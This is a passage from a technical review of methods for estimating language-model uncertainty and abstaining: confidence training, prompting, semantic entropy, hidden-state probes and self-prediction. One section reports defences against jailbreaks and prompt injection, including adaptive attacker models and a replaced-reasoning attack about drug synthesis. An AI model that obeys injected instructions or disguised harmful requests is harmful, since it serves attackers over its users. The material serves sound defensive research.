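The next table compares RLEC with ordinary training on correctness and with RLCR, where an external threshold was applied to the model's stated confidence. The comparison uses ten values of the threshold t, from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the threshold, averaged over the ten thresholds. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and an abstention scores 0.

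| Model and training | Accuracy if it always answers | Shortfall, in points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, correctness only | 58.2% | 4.9 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B, correctness only | 64.0% | 4.5 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 | 0.261 |

Neither method costs much accuracy. RLEC meets the thresholds more closely at both sizes, but on the smaller model RLCR earns more points.

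Performance was much worse on obscure facts than these pooled figures suggest. On SimpleQA-Verified, the 30B model trained with RLEC could answer only 8% of the questions correctly, and it fell short of the requested accuracy by 37 points on average. Its score was −0.13, so a system that never answered would have done better. It also scored slightly below zero on AA-Omniscience, another benchmark of factual questions, and RLCR did worse on both. The training data consisted of maths problems and HotpotQA questions with documents attached, so it may have done little to improve the models' confidence estimates for facts recalled from memory.

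### Prompting alone

Many developers use a model through an interface that doesn't let them train it. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a prompt alone can get a model to state its confidence and abstain. The prompt asks for a confidence score, announces payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and lists five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With these payoffs, a model should answer only if it is at least 70% likely to be right.

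Zong and colleagues tested I-CALM on questions from PopQA. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether abstaining had avoided an error. The table compares I-CALM with a plain question, a prompt that permits "I don't know", and an outside rule that ranks answers by stated confidence and accepts the highest-ranked ones, keeping as many as I-CALM did. Each cell gives coverage, then the error rate among the answers given.

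| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97%, 53% | 100%, 44% | 96%, 68% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29%, 22% | 70%, 33% | 0.2%, 12% |
| Outside rule on stated confidence | 56%, 32% | 71%, 33% | 45%, 57% |
| I-CALM | 56%, 36% | 71%, 32% | 45%, 52% |

I-CALM lowers the error rate on all three models, and it doesn't make Llama abstain almost every time, as simple permission to abstain did. It does clearly better than the outside rule on Llama, slightly better on Gemini, and worse on GPT-5 mini.

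However, all three models scored worse with I-CALM under the announced scoring rule than a model that always abstained, which would have earned 0.40 points per question. GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21.

The models also did not respond to the payoffs in proportion to their size. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which should make GPT-5 mini answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Its error rate hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. They then offered 40 points for abstaining, which made abstaining always the better choice. The error rate fell to 28.5%, but the model still answered 68% of the questions on which it was right. Stating payoffs in a prompt thus encourages abstaining but does not set a precise threshold for it, in line with the poor response to stated penalties in earlier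 experiments.

Removing the request for a confidence score unexpectedly cut I-CALM's coverage on GPT-5 mini from 56% to 25%, and the model withheld many more answers that would have been right.

### What a spoken confidence leaves out

Stated confidence needs no access to the model's internals, and a person can read it. It can also separate right answers from wrong ones better than other signals from the output. On PopQA, the Llama 3 8B answers with the highest stated confidence had an error rate of 57%, compared with 61% when the same share of answers was selected by token probability.

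But putting confidence into words discards detail. The RLCR models that He and colleagues tested stated only multiples of 0.1, although the prompt allowed any number of decimals. A gate with a threshold of 0.91, which suits an error penalty of 10, would pass only answers with a stated confidence of 1.0. A probe's score varies continuously, so a developer can place the threshold anywhere. RLEC recovers some of this precision without a probe. Its abstention rate on competition maths rose steadily as the threshold in the prompt increased in steps of 0.01.

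A model's stated confidence also comes late. In Tan and colleagues' set-up, the model states it only after writing its reasoning, its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, whereas a probe can score the question before the model writes anything, or stop an answer at the first doubtful name. A single confidence for a whole answer doesn't show which part is wrong. Wu and colleagues extend their method to give a separate confidence for each step of a solution, which requires more text.

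A model's stated confidence may also fail to reflect what it has worked out. In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, average stated confidence settled at about 10% while accuracy kept improving. In one reply, the model wrote that a supplied document gave the answer directly, then gave its confidence as 10 out of 100. Tan and colleagues suspect that it was using a scale from 0 to 10 and that training had reinforced the mistake. Most repeat runs did not have the problem. Kumaran found that stated confidence follows a model's readiness to commit more than its correctness, which raises a similar doubt, though those models had not been trained with a calibration reward.

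Some reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a reply will earn. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the prediction estimates the probability of being right, without the model having to state its confidence. Wu and colleagues read the critic's output at the last token of the answer and found it a strong baseline. Keeping the critic after training means running another network, whereas a probe uses hidden states that the model has already computed. Neither Tan and colleagues nor He and colleagues compared their trained models with a probe on the same questions, so the accuracy lost by relying on stated confidence is still unmeasured.

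## How does this compare with testing or training for consistency?

A developer who sees only a model's text can ask the model how confident it is, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The amount of disagreement is then the uncertainty estimate, and a gate can apply a threshold to it as it would to a probe's score. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised or cluttered request as it would to the plain one. It changes the model's behaviour in advance and doesn't produce a score that a gate could use.

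### From voting to semantic entropy

Repeated sampling began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), a model writes several chains of reasoning for the same problem, and the program keeps the most common final answer. This improved results for all four language models tested.

Voting works when the wrong answers are spread out. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. With enough samples, the right answer wins the vote. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting over many samples reduces the chance of being right from 40% to almost zero.

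*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) used agreement between responses to find errors in longer text. The method samples more responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the first one. If a biography mentions an invented prize, the other responses probably won't mention it. The test set was 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. The best version of the method had a language model make the comparisons, which took a lot of computation.

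Any such method has to recognise that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar developed semantic entropy for this purpose. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, compute it in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a separate language model.
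3. Compute H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose seven answers say that a bridge opened in 1912, two say 1921 and one says 1907. Then

H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. The entropy doesn't depend on which group is right, so it is still 0.80 if the bridge opened in 1921.

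### Predicting disagreement from one hidden state

Sampling ten answers to a question takes roughly ten times as much compute as sampling one. Kossen and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state. For each training question, they recorded the model's hidden state, sampled ten answers, and labelled the question "high" or "low" depending on the answers' semantic entropy. The labels depend only on how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, so the probe can be trained without knowing the correct answers.

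The probes predicted these labels with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well from the end of the question as from the end of the answer. Their estimates also changed when the model received new information. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages.

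Semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training data. On unfamiliar datasets, the semantic entropy probes did better by 8 to 11 AUROC points for short answers and 2 to 6 points for long ones, possibly because a correctness probe learns which subjects the model is good at in the training data, and this does not carry over. Sampling still did better than either probe on these datasets.

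| Estimator | Extra answers per question | What it reads | Labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | Text | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0 | Hidden states | None, but ten samples per training question |
| Correctness probe | 0 | Hidden states | Right or wrong for each training answer |

Sampling is the only one of the three methods that works with a commercial model whose internals are closed. It can compute a score without labelled examples, but a developer who wants a threshold with a known error rate needs them for all three methods.

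### Which detects more errors?

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* compared the three on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medicine (MedicalQA). The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the models.

| Estimator | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
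| Average log-probability | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Both probes combined | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy and correctness probe | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.691 |

Among the single scores, sampling did best on all three datasets. It beat the correctness probe in eight of the twelve model-dataset pairs and tied in one. The probe's clearest win on TriviaQA was with Qwen3 4B, where it scored 0.888 and sampling scored 0.844. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

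The probes were also at a disadvantage because they read only the end of the question and were trained on just 700 questions per dataset. Obeso and colleagues' detector, which outperformed semantic entropy, was trained on about 25,000 answers. The results therefore don't show that sampling beats a well-trained probe that reads the answer.

The paper concludes that adding a correctness probe to an entropy score generally helps. Its AUROC figures only partly support this for semantic entropy, where the combination did better than semantic entropy alone in five of the twelve pairs and worse in seven. A likely reason is that the combination learned its weights from the probe's predictions on its own training questions, where a probe looks more accurate than it is on new questions. Combining the two probes is more promising, because they nearly matched sampling on TriviaQA without generating any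 extra answers.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for probes. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000, while no sampling method exceeded 0.541. But the answers came from the benchmarks, and the sampling methods did not use them. If a benchmark supplies a right and a wrong answer to the same question, sampling from the question gives both the same score, apart from random variation, so an AUROC near 0.5 is inevitable. Aiersilan points out this mismatch. Because of it, the results provide little evidence about which method would make the better gate.

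When only text is available, a classifier trained on several signals can outperform a single measure of disagreement. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers from Mistral 7B, asked for step-by-step reasoning and reworded the question, using 28 to 30 model runs per question. Across seven pooled datasets, the trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. A version with five runs reached 0.780.

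However, the classifier scored only 0.54 to 0.75 when Bera and colleagues trained and tested it on each dataset separately. Smaller training sets may explain part of the drop. Pooling the datasets may also have inflated the pooled score, because error rates ranged from 27% to 85% between datasets and a classifier could score well by recognising which dataset a question came from.

Both approaches miss some errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B could recall individual facts about scientists but failed on questions that paired them. On these errors, detectors based on hidden states scored 0.57 to 0.66, and detectors based on output uncertainty scored 0.53 to 0.58. A check against the scientists' full profiles scored 0.99.

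### When the model repeats its mistake

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as if it were always right, so drawing more samples won't reveal the mistake.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. They tested detectors on correct answers mixed with either consistent or inconsistent errors. The table gives the mean AUROC over four models and two datasets.

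| Detector | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy does slightly worse than chance at telling these errors from right answers, because the errors are consistent by definition and right answers sometimes vary. The probes lose accuracy too, but they still separate most consistent errors from right answers. This is the strongest argument for reading hidden states instead of sampling. However, Tan and colleagues trained separate probes for each kind of error, and a deployed probe would have to handle both at once.

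Output probabilities can also retain information that the sampled text loses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which two models gave an average probability of at least 95%. On these answers, agreement among samples detected errors with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54, while the entropy of the final layer's token probabilities reached 0.69 to 0.73.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, warn that part of the contrast between consistent and inconsistent errors is circular, because a detector based on agreement must do worse on one group if agreement defines the groups. They sampled three answers per question and first separated errors by whether a majority of the samples agreed. Measures of variation that did not reuse this grouping still did worse on the repeated errors, but by only 0.08 to 0.29 AUROC, compared with 0.35 to 0.46 for the agreement score.

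The share of errors that repeat depends heavily on the model and on how strictly one defines repetition. Darshan and colleagues found shares from 16% to 77%. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) used a stricter definition, requiring ten identical responses, and found a share of about 12% for Llama 3 8B on questions about Wikipedia passages. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers when it is unsure, so that sampling can reveal its uncertainty.

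Larger models do not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while consistent ones stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. The errors that remain in a stronger model are therefore harder to catch by sampling. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and other leading models gave the same answer in all five samples for 92% to 97% of the questions on a law school admission test, and they repeated their few errors in all five.

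*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that a gate based on agreement can pass many wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A gate that passed these answers would score above zero only if a wrong answer lost less than about 1.1 times what a right answer earned. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that its samples agreed partly because it favoured certain positions.

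These are older models that do not reason at length before answering. A small check on newer Claude models that do reason at length gave mixed results. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 20% were wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

Reasoning itself makes errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

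C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give the particular answer a. If four of six wrong answers say 12 and two say 15, C is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. Switching reasoning on raised C in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, typically by about 0.13. On a set of 500 maths problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model.

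The two conditions produce errors on different problems, because reasoning also makes the model more accurate. But C still rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that were difficult under both conditions. Voting remained useful, since reasoning cut the share of problems with mostly wrong samples by a factor of 2.7. Weighting the votes by confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

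Agreement among samples is still a good way to decide how much compute to use. In Ding's simulations, stopping once the samples agreed used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate.

Using a second model helps when the two make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time, which is why the extra probe improves detection in the table. Ding found more overlap on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed the same 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as often as chance would predict with three wrong options. Agreement between different companies' models is therefore not independent confirmation. For false beliefs that a model holds firmly, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends comparing the answer with outside evidence.

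### False claims that follow false claims

In long text, a model can be consistent about an error because it builds on what it has already written. A model that invents a university for a scientist may be uncertain when it generates the name. Once the name is in the text, the scientist's department and supervisor have to fit it, and the model can appear less uncertain as it continues.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Claude had used web search to judge which claims were unsupported. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on those that started a run of false claims. In the largest model, it was 0.167 for the claims that followed and 0.255 for those that started a run. Across the four models, 10,900 false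 claims followed another and 2,858 started a run. This ratio shrank as the models grew, from six to one in the smallest to about two to one in the largest.

A gate based on semantic entropy would thus give lower scores to most of the false claims in these answers. The comparison covers only false claims, so it is less clear how many the gate would miss. If true claims scored even lower, a threshold could separate true claims from false ones. Chakrabarti presents the result as evidence about how such errors arise and does not claim to compare detectors.

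Chakrabarti also argues that the model cannot detect the risk that one fabrication will lead to another. Chakrabarti measures this risk by how much the model's token probabilities differ from a stronger model's, and a score computed from the model's own probabilities alone cannot recover that difference. But a hidden state contains information that the probabilities discard, so the argument does not rule out detecting the risk with a probe. In practice, a gate on long text should act on the first doubtful claim, before the model builds on it.

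### Training a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training pairs a plain request, such as one for instructions to make a weapon, with a jailbreak that disguises the same request. It trains the model to respond to the jailbreak as the original model responded to the plain request. If the original model refused the plain request, the trained model should refuse both.

The same idea can protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page. Here the plain version is the page without the hidden instructions, and the model learns to carry on with the user's task.

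Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of doing this. Output-level training has the model reproduce, token by token, the original's reasoning and answer to the plain prompt. Activation-level training compares hidden states instead, and minimises

Σ ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²,

where h comes from the model in training and h₀ from a frozen copy of the original. The sum covers every layer but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, typically about six. These are mostly the formatting tokens that close the user's message and open the model's reply. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and this method needs none of them for training.

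Shah and colleagues tested both methods on five reasoning models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. The jailbreak training sets contained only about 100 pairs per model, plus 100 harmless prompts to preserve normal behaviour. Both methods worked well against fixed jailbreaks, and activation-level training cut the success rate to 4% or less on four of the five models.

In a harder test with adaptive attackers, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attacks succeeded against undefended models almost every time. Activation-level training reduced jailbreak success to near zero on three models, while output-level training was less reliable.

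The results for prompt injection were more mixed. On GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after output-level training, compared with 29.6% after activation-level training. The adaptive attacker, however, succeeded 57.4% of the time after output-level training and 37.0% after activation-level training. Activation-level training was more robust to adaptive injection on four of the five models, but neither method gave Gemma 4 E4B much protection. Activation-level training also reduced general ability slightly more, with MMLU scores a few points lower.

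In one example, the researchers replaced each model's reasoning with a passage in which the undefended model had already agreed to help make a drug. The model with activation-level training still refused, while the one with output-level training continued with the instructions.

Like sampling, consistency training doesn't address errors that a model makes consistently. It trains the model to respond to disguised versions of a request as the original model responded to the plain version. If the original complied with a harmful request or accepted a false claim, the trained model learns to do the same for the disguised versions.

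The larger difference is that a gate gives developers more control after training. A trained model runs at its normal speed and needs no second check, but it produces no estimate of how close it came to complying. Without that estimate, a developer cannot send doubtful cases to a person or set a stricter threshold for drug doses than for trivia. Shah and colleagues did find a direction in the hidden states that raises or lowers the trained model's tendency to refuse. Adding that direction as a fixed vector allows only crude control, because it makes the same adjustment for every request without estimating the request's risk.

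Developers can use consistency training to make the model harder to fool and a gate to catch the remaining failures. Consistency training deliberately changes the hidden states that a probe reads, and Shire and Kim found that even ordinary model updates could multiply a fixed probe's false alarms. A developer should therefore train the model first, then set the probe's threshold on the trained model.

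## How does this compare with having a model predict itself?

Sampling measures uncertainty only after a model has answered a question several times. Self-prediction forecasts what the model will do, or whether it will be right, before it answers. The two predictions can differ because a model may be almost certain to answer but likely to be wrong. A forecast can come from a probe on the model's hidden states or from asking the model how likely it is to succeed.

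### Judging an answer and forecasting success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied both judging and forecasting, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. For judging, they showed a model a question and an answer it had sampled earlier, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true", which they called P(True). P(True) separated right from wrong short answers better when the prompt also listed other sampled answers to the same question.

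For forecasting, they defined P(IK), short for "I know", as the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know" into the training data, making the target probability two-thirds. They then trained the whole model, with an extra output at the question's last token. They also tried training the model to state a percentage in words, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

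The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC for predicting which questions it would usually get right.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia helped with all the other tasks, but calibration often did not transfer to them. On the missing-word task, the trivia-trained forecasts were uniformly low. Their mean squared error was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

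The forecast also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although training had used only questions without added text. A system that searches for sources could therefore run the forecast again after the search to check whether the new text is likely to help.

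### Forecasting what a model will do

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to forecast behaviour that anyone can check from the output, such as which option the model will choose. The probes read the prompt's last token in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe made a forecast only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, set so that at least 90% of the forecasts on held-out data were right.

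They first used the probes to skip written reasoning. The model normally wrote an explanation before classifying a text or choosing an answer. If the probe was confident about the final choice, the system returned that choice immediately. Across 27 datasets, this cut forward passes by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Average accuracy rose slightly, partly because the probe tended to mispredict the model's choice on questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

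The baseline for this saving is having the model write an explanation every time. Many of the tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, need little reasoning, so asking the model to answer directly might save a similar amount.

The probes also forecast whether the model would answer or decline. Their confidence was high enough for a forecast on 15% of the questions in KnownUnknown, 44% in SelfAware and 83% in WildJailbreak, and over 90% of these forecasts were right. KnownUnknown and SelfAware mix answerable and unanswerable questions. WildJailbreak mixes harmless and malicious requests, so it tests refusal rather than abstention. The model was prompted to refuse malicious requests, so a probe that only recognised such requests would do well.

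Other behaviour was harder to forecast. The probes could predict for only about 4% of questions whether the model would express low confidence, and their predictions were less reliable when its outputs were longer.

Predicting a model's behaviour can save computation, but it cannot replace estimating whether the model's answer will be wrong. A prediction that the model will answer can be correct even when the answer is a confident error, so relying on it would let the error through. Predicting whether the model will comply with a request is more useful for preventing harm, but only alongside an estimate of risk, because the model should comply with most requests.

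### Forecasting whether the answer will be right

Ashok and May trained probes to predict when a model would answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly, but the probes' accuracy was close to chance. They suggest that a probe cannot detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, got much better results from an even simpler probe. They averaged the hidden states at the end of questions that a model answered correctly (μ₁) and incorrectly (μ₀). The direction w = μ₁ − μ₀ points from failure to success, and a new question with hidden state h gets the score

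(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They found this direction from trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other subjects.

They compared the score with two alternatives. In one, the model states its chance of success as a percentage. In the other, a classifier called an assessor predicts success from a numerical representation of the question's text, computed by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

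| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Outside GSM8K, the probe beat the model's own report in every case except Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where the model's stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe scored 0.835. The same model's stated confidence also beat the probe on GSM8K, by 0.598 to 0.499. On trivia, the assessor, which did not see the models' internals, did best for five of the six models. It had learned which questions each model tends to fail, and this helped less on new subjects.

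Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because lucky guesses make the labels noisy. Ashok and May's test differs in this respect, but luck alone is unlikely to make forecasts useless. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest, getting 10 right. A probe that perfectly separated known questions from guesses would still predict correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93.

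A more likely cause is the reasoning between the question and the answer. Ashok and May's model wrote an explanation before choosing, which could introduce or correct a mistake after the probe had made its forecast. In *No Answer Needed*, the forecasts worked for factual questions and one-step sums but hardly at all for GSM8K problems, which take several steps. The hidden state at the end of a factual question may already show whether the model recognises the subject, as it did in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments. There may be little sign at that point of whether the model will get a long calculation right.

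The subject of the training questions also matters. Probes trained on GSM8K predicted success on those problems reasonably well, so the hidden states contain some information about it, but that information lies along a different direction from the one for trivia. A developer therefore cannot assume that a probe trained on trivia will predict errors in general.

### What a trained forecast learns

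In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) investigated what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. They used multiple-choice questions that the model answers without writing any reasoning. They defined accuracy as the probability the model assigns to the correct option, so a lucky guess cannot distort the label.

Yax and colleagues combined adapters with a linear probe on the last layer. They trained ten small open models separately on science questions, medical exam questions and generated arithmetic, with four or ten answer options, and held out whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing. The adapters were used only to make the forecast and left the adapted model unable to answer questions, so a deployed system would also have to run the original model.

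Before training, the models' stated chances of success had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's forecasts had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this improvement may come from replacing the stated chances with a probe, because that change and the training happened together.

Yax and colleagues then compared the forecasts with a second quantity, which they call output consistency:

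consistency = 1 − H / ln M.

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, using natural logarithms, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

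On the held-out medical topics, the forecasts of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency but only 0.81 with accuracy. The forecasts were high when the model strongly favoured the right option, but often also when it strongly favoured a wrong one. They never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's true accuracy was far lower on many questions.

On the science and medicine datasets, most of the ten models' forecasts correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. The correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher on average. On arithmetic, it was 0.27 lower than the correlation with accuracy, and Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy.

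The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions were to the training data, rather than on arithmetic itself. The held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, and the training data included easy additions and harder multiplications. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the forecasts again followed consistency. They also used numerical representations of the text to measure how far each test question was from the nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the forecast tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy.

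Forecasts began to follow consistency early in training. They came to match accuracy only after longer training on science and medicine, and then almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the held-out topics. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network, the forecasts still followed consistency but mostly stopped following accuracy. The probe was therefore probably not just copying the output probabilities, which the model computes after the last layer.

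Yax and colleagues liken following consistency to having first-person knowledge, because it uses the model's current state and works on any subject. They liken following accuracy to having third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model succeed at some subjects and fail at others. That knowledge does not extend far beyond the subjects observed.

Training a forecast may therefore not help a gate catch confident errors on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose a model gives one option 97% on each of 100 questions from a new field, and the favoured option is right on 70 of them. A forecast that follows consistency is about 0.88 for every question. With an error penalty of L = 3, all 100 answers pass the threshold of 0.75, and the system loses 20 points overall. Raising the threshold cannot separate the 30 errors from the right answers, because all 100 have the same forecast.

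On multiple-choice questions, such a forecast also adds little to a single run of the original model, since a program can compute consistency directly from the option probabilities. It could be more useful for free text, where measuring consistency takes repeated sampling.

Confident errors may still be detectable from a model's hidden states. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that probes trained specifically on repeated errors can separate most of them from right answers, so the hidden states may contain evidence that training on a general mix of questions does not extract. Yax and colleagues tested only small models, compressed to 4 bits, on questions that needed no written reasoning, so larger or reasoning models might behave differently.

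### Does a model have better access than an observer?

In philosophy, privileged access is a way of knowing one's own mental state that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel directly but other people have to infer from what you say and do. The equivalent question for language models is whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can. If another model does just as well, a developer can monitor a closed commercial model with a small open one. Otherwise, the developer needs the original model's hidden states.

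A correct self-report is not enough to show privileged access. After writing a sentence, a model can sometimes tell what its sampling temperature was, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gives a second model the same prompt and sentence and asks it to infer the temperature. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the second model does equally well, so the evidence was in the text.

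Results are mixed on whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. In experiments by Felix Binder and colleagues, models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models did, but often only in simple settings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect one of the two models. The model trained on its own behaviour did no better than the other model trained on the same data.

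Kadavath and colleagues found that models had a small advantage in predicting their own correctness. They compared two models with the same architecture but different training text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average forecast of its own correctness was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78.3% of these questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done equally well, and the comparison therefore shows little about privileged access.

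Xiao and colleagues' other results are stronger evidence that a record of past performance is valuable. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge finished answers from eight models, and it beat versions trained on a single model's answers by 0.041 AUROC on average. It was trained on eight times as many examples as each of those versions, so the extra data may explain part of the gain. Still, adding other models' answers did not hurt, which suggests that much of what makes an answer unreliable is common to many models.

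This overlap can also hide privileged information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well. But the three models they compared were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one model would succeed also helped to predict the others' success.

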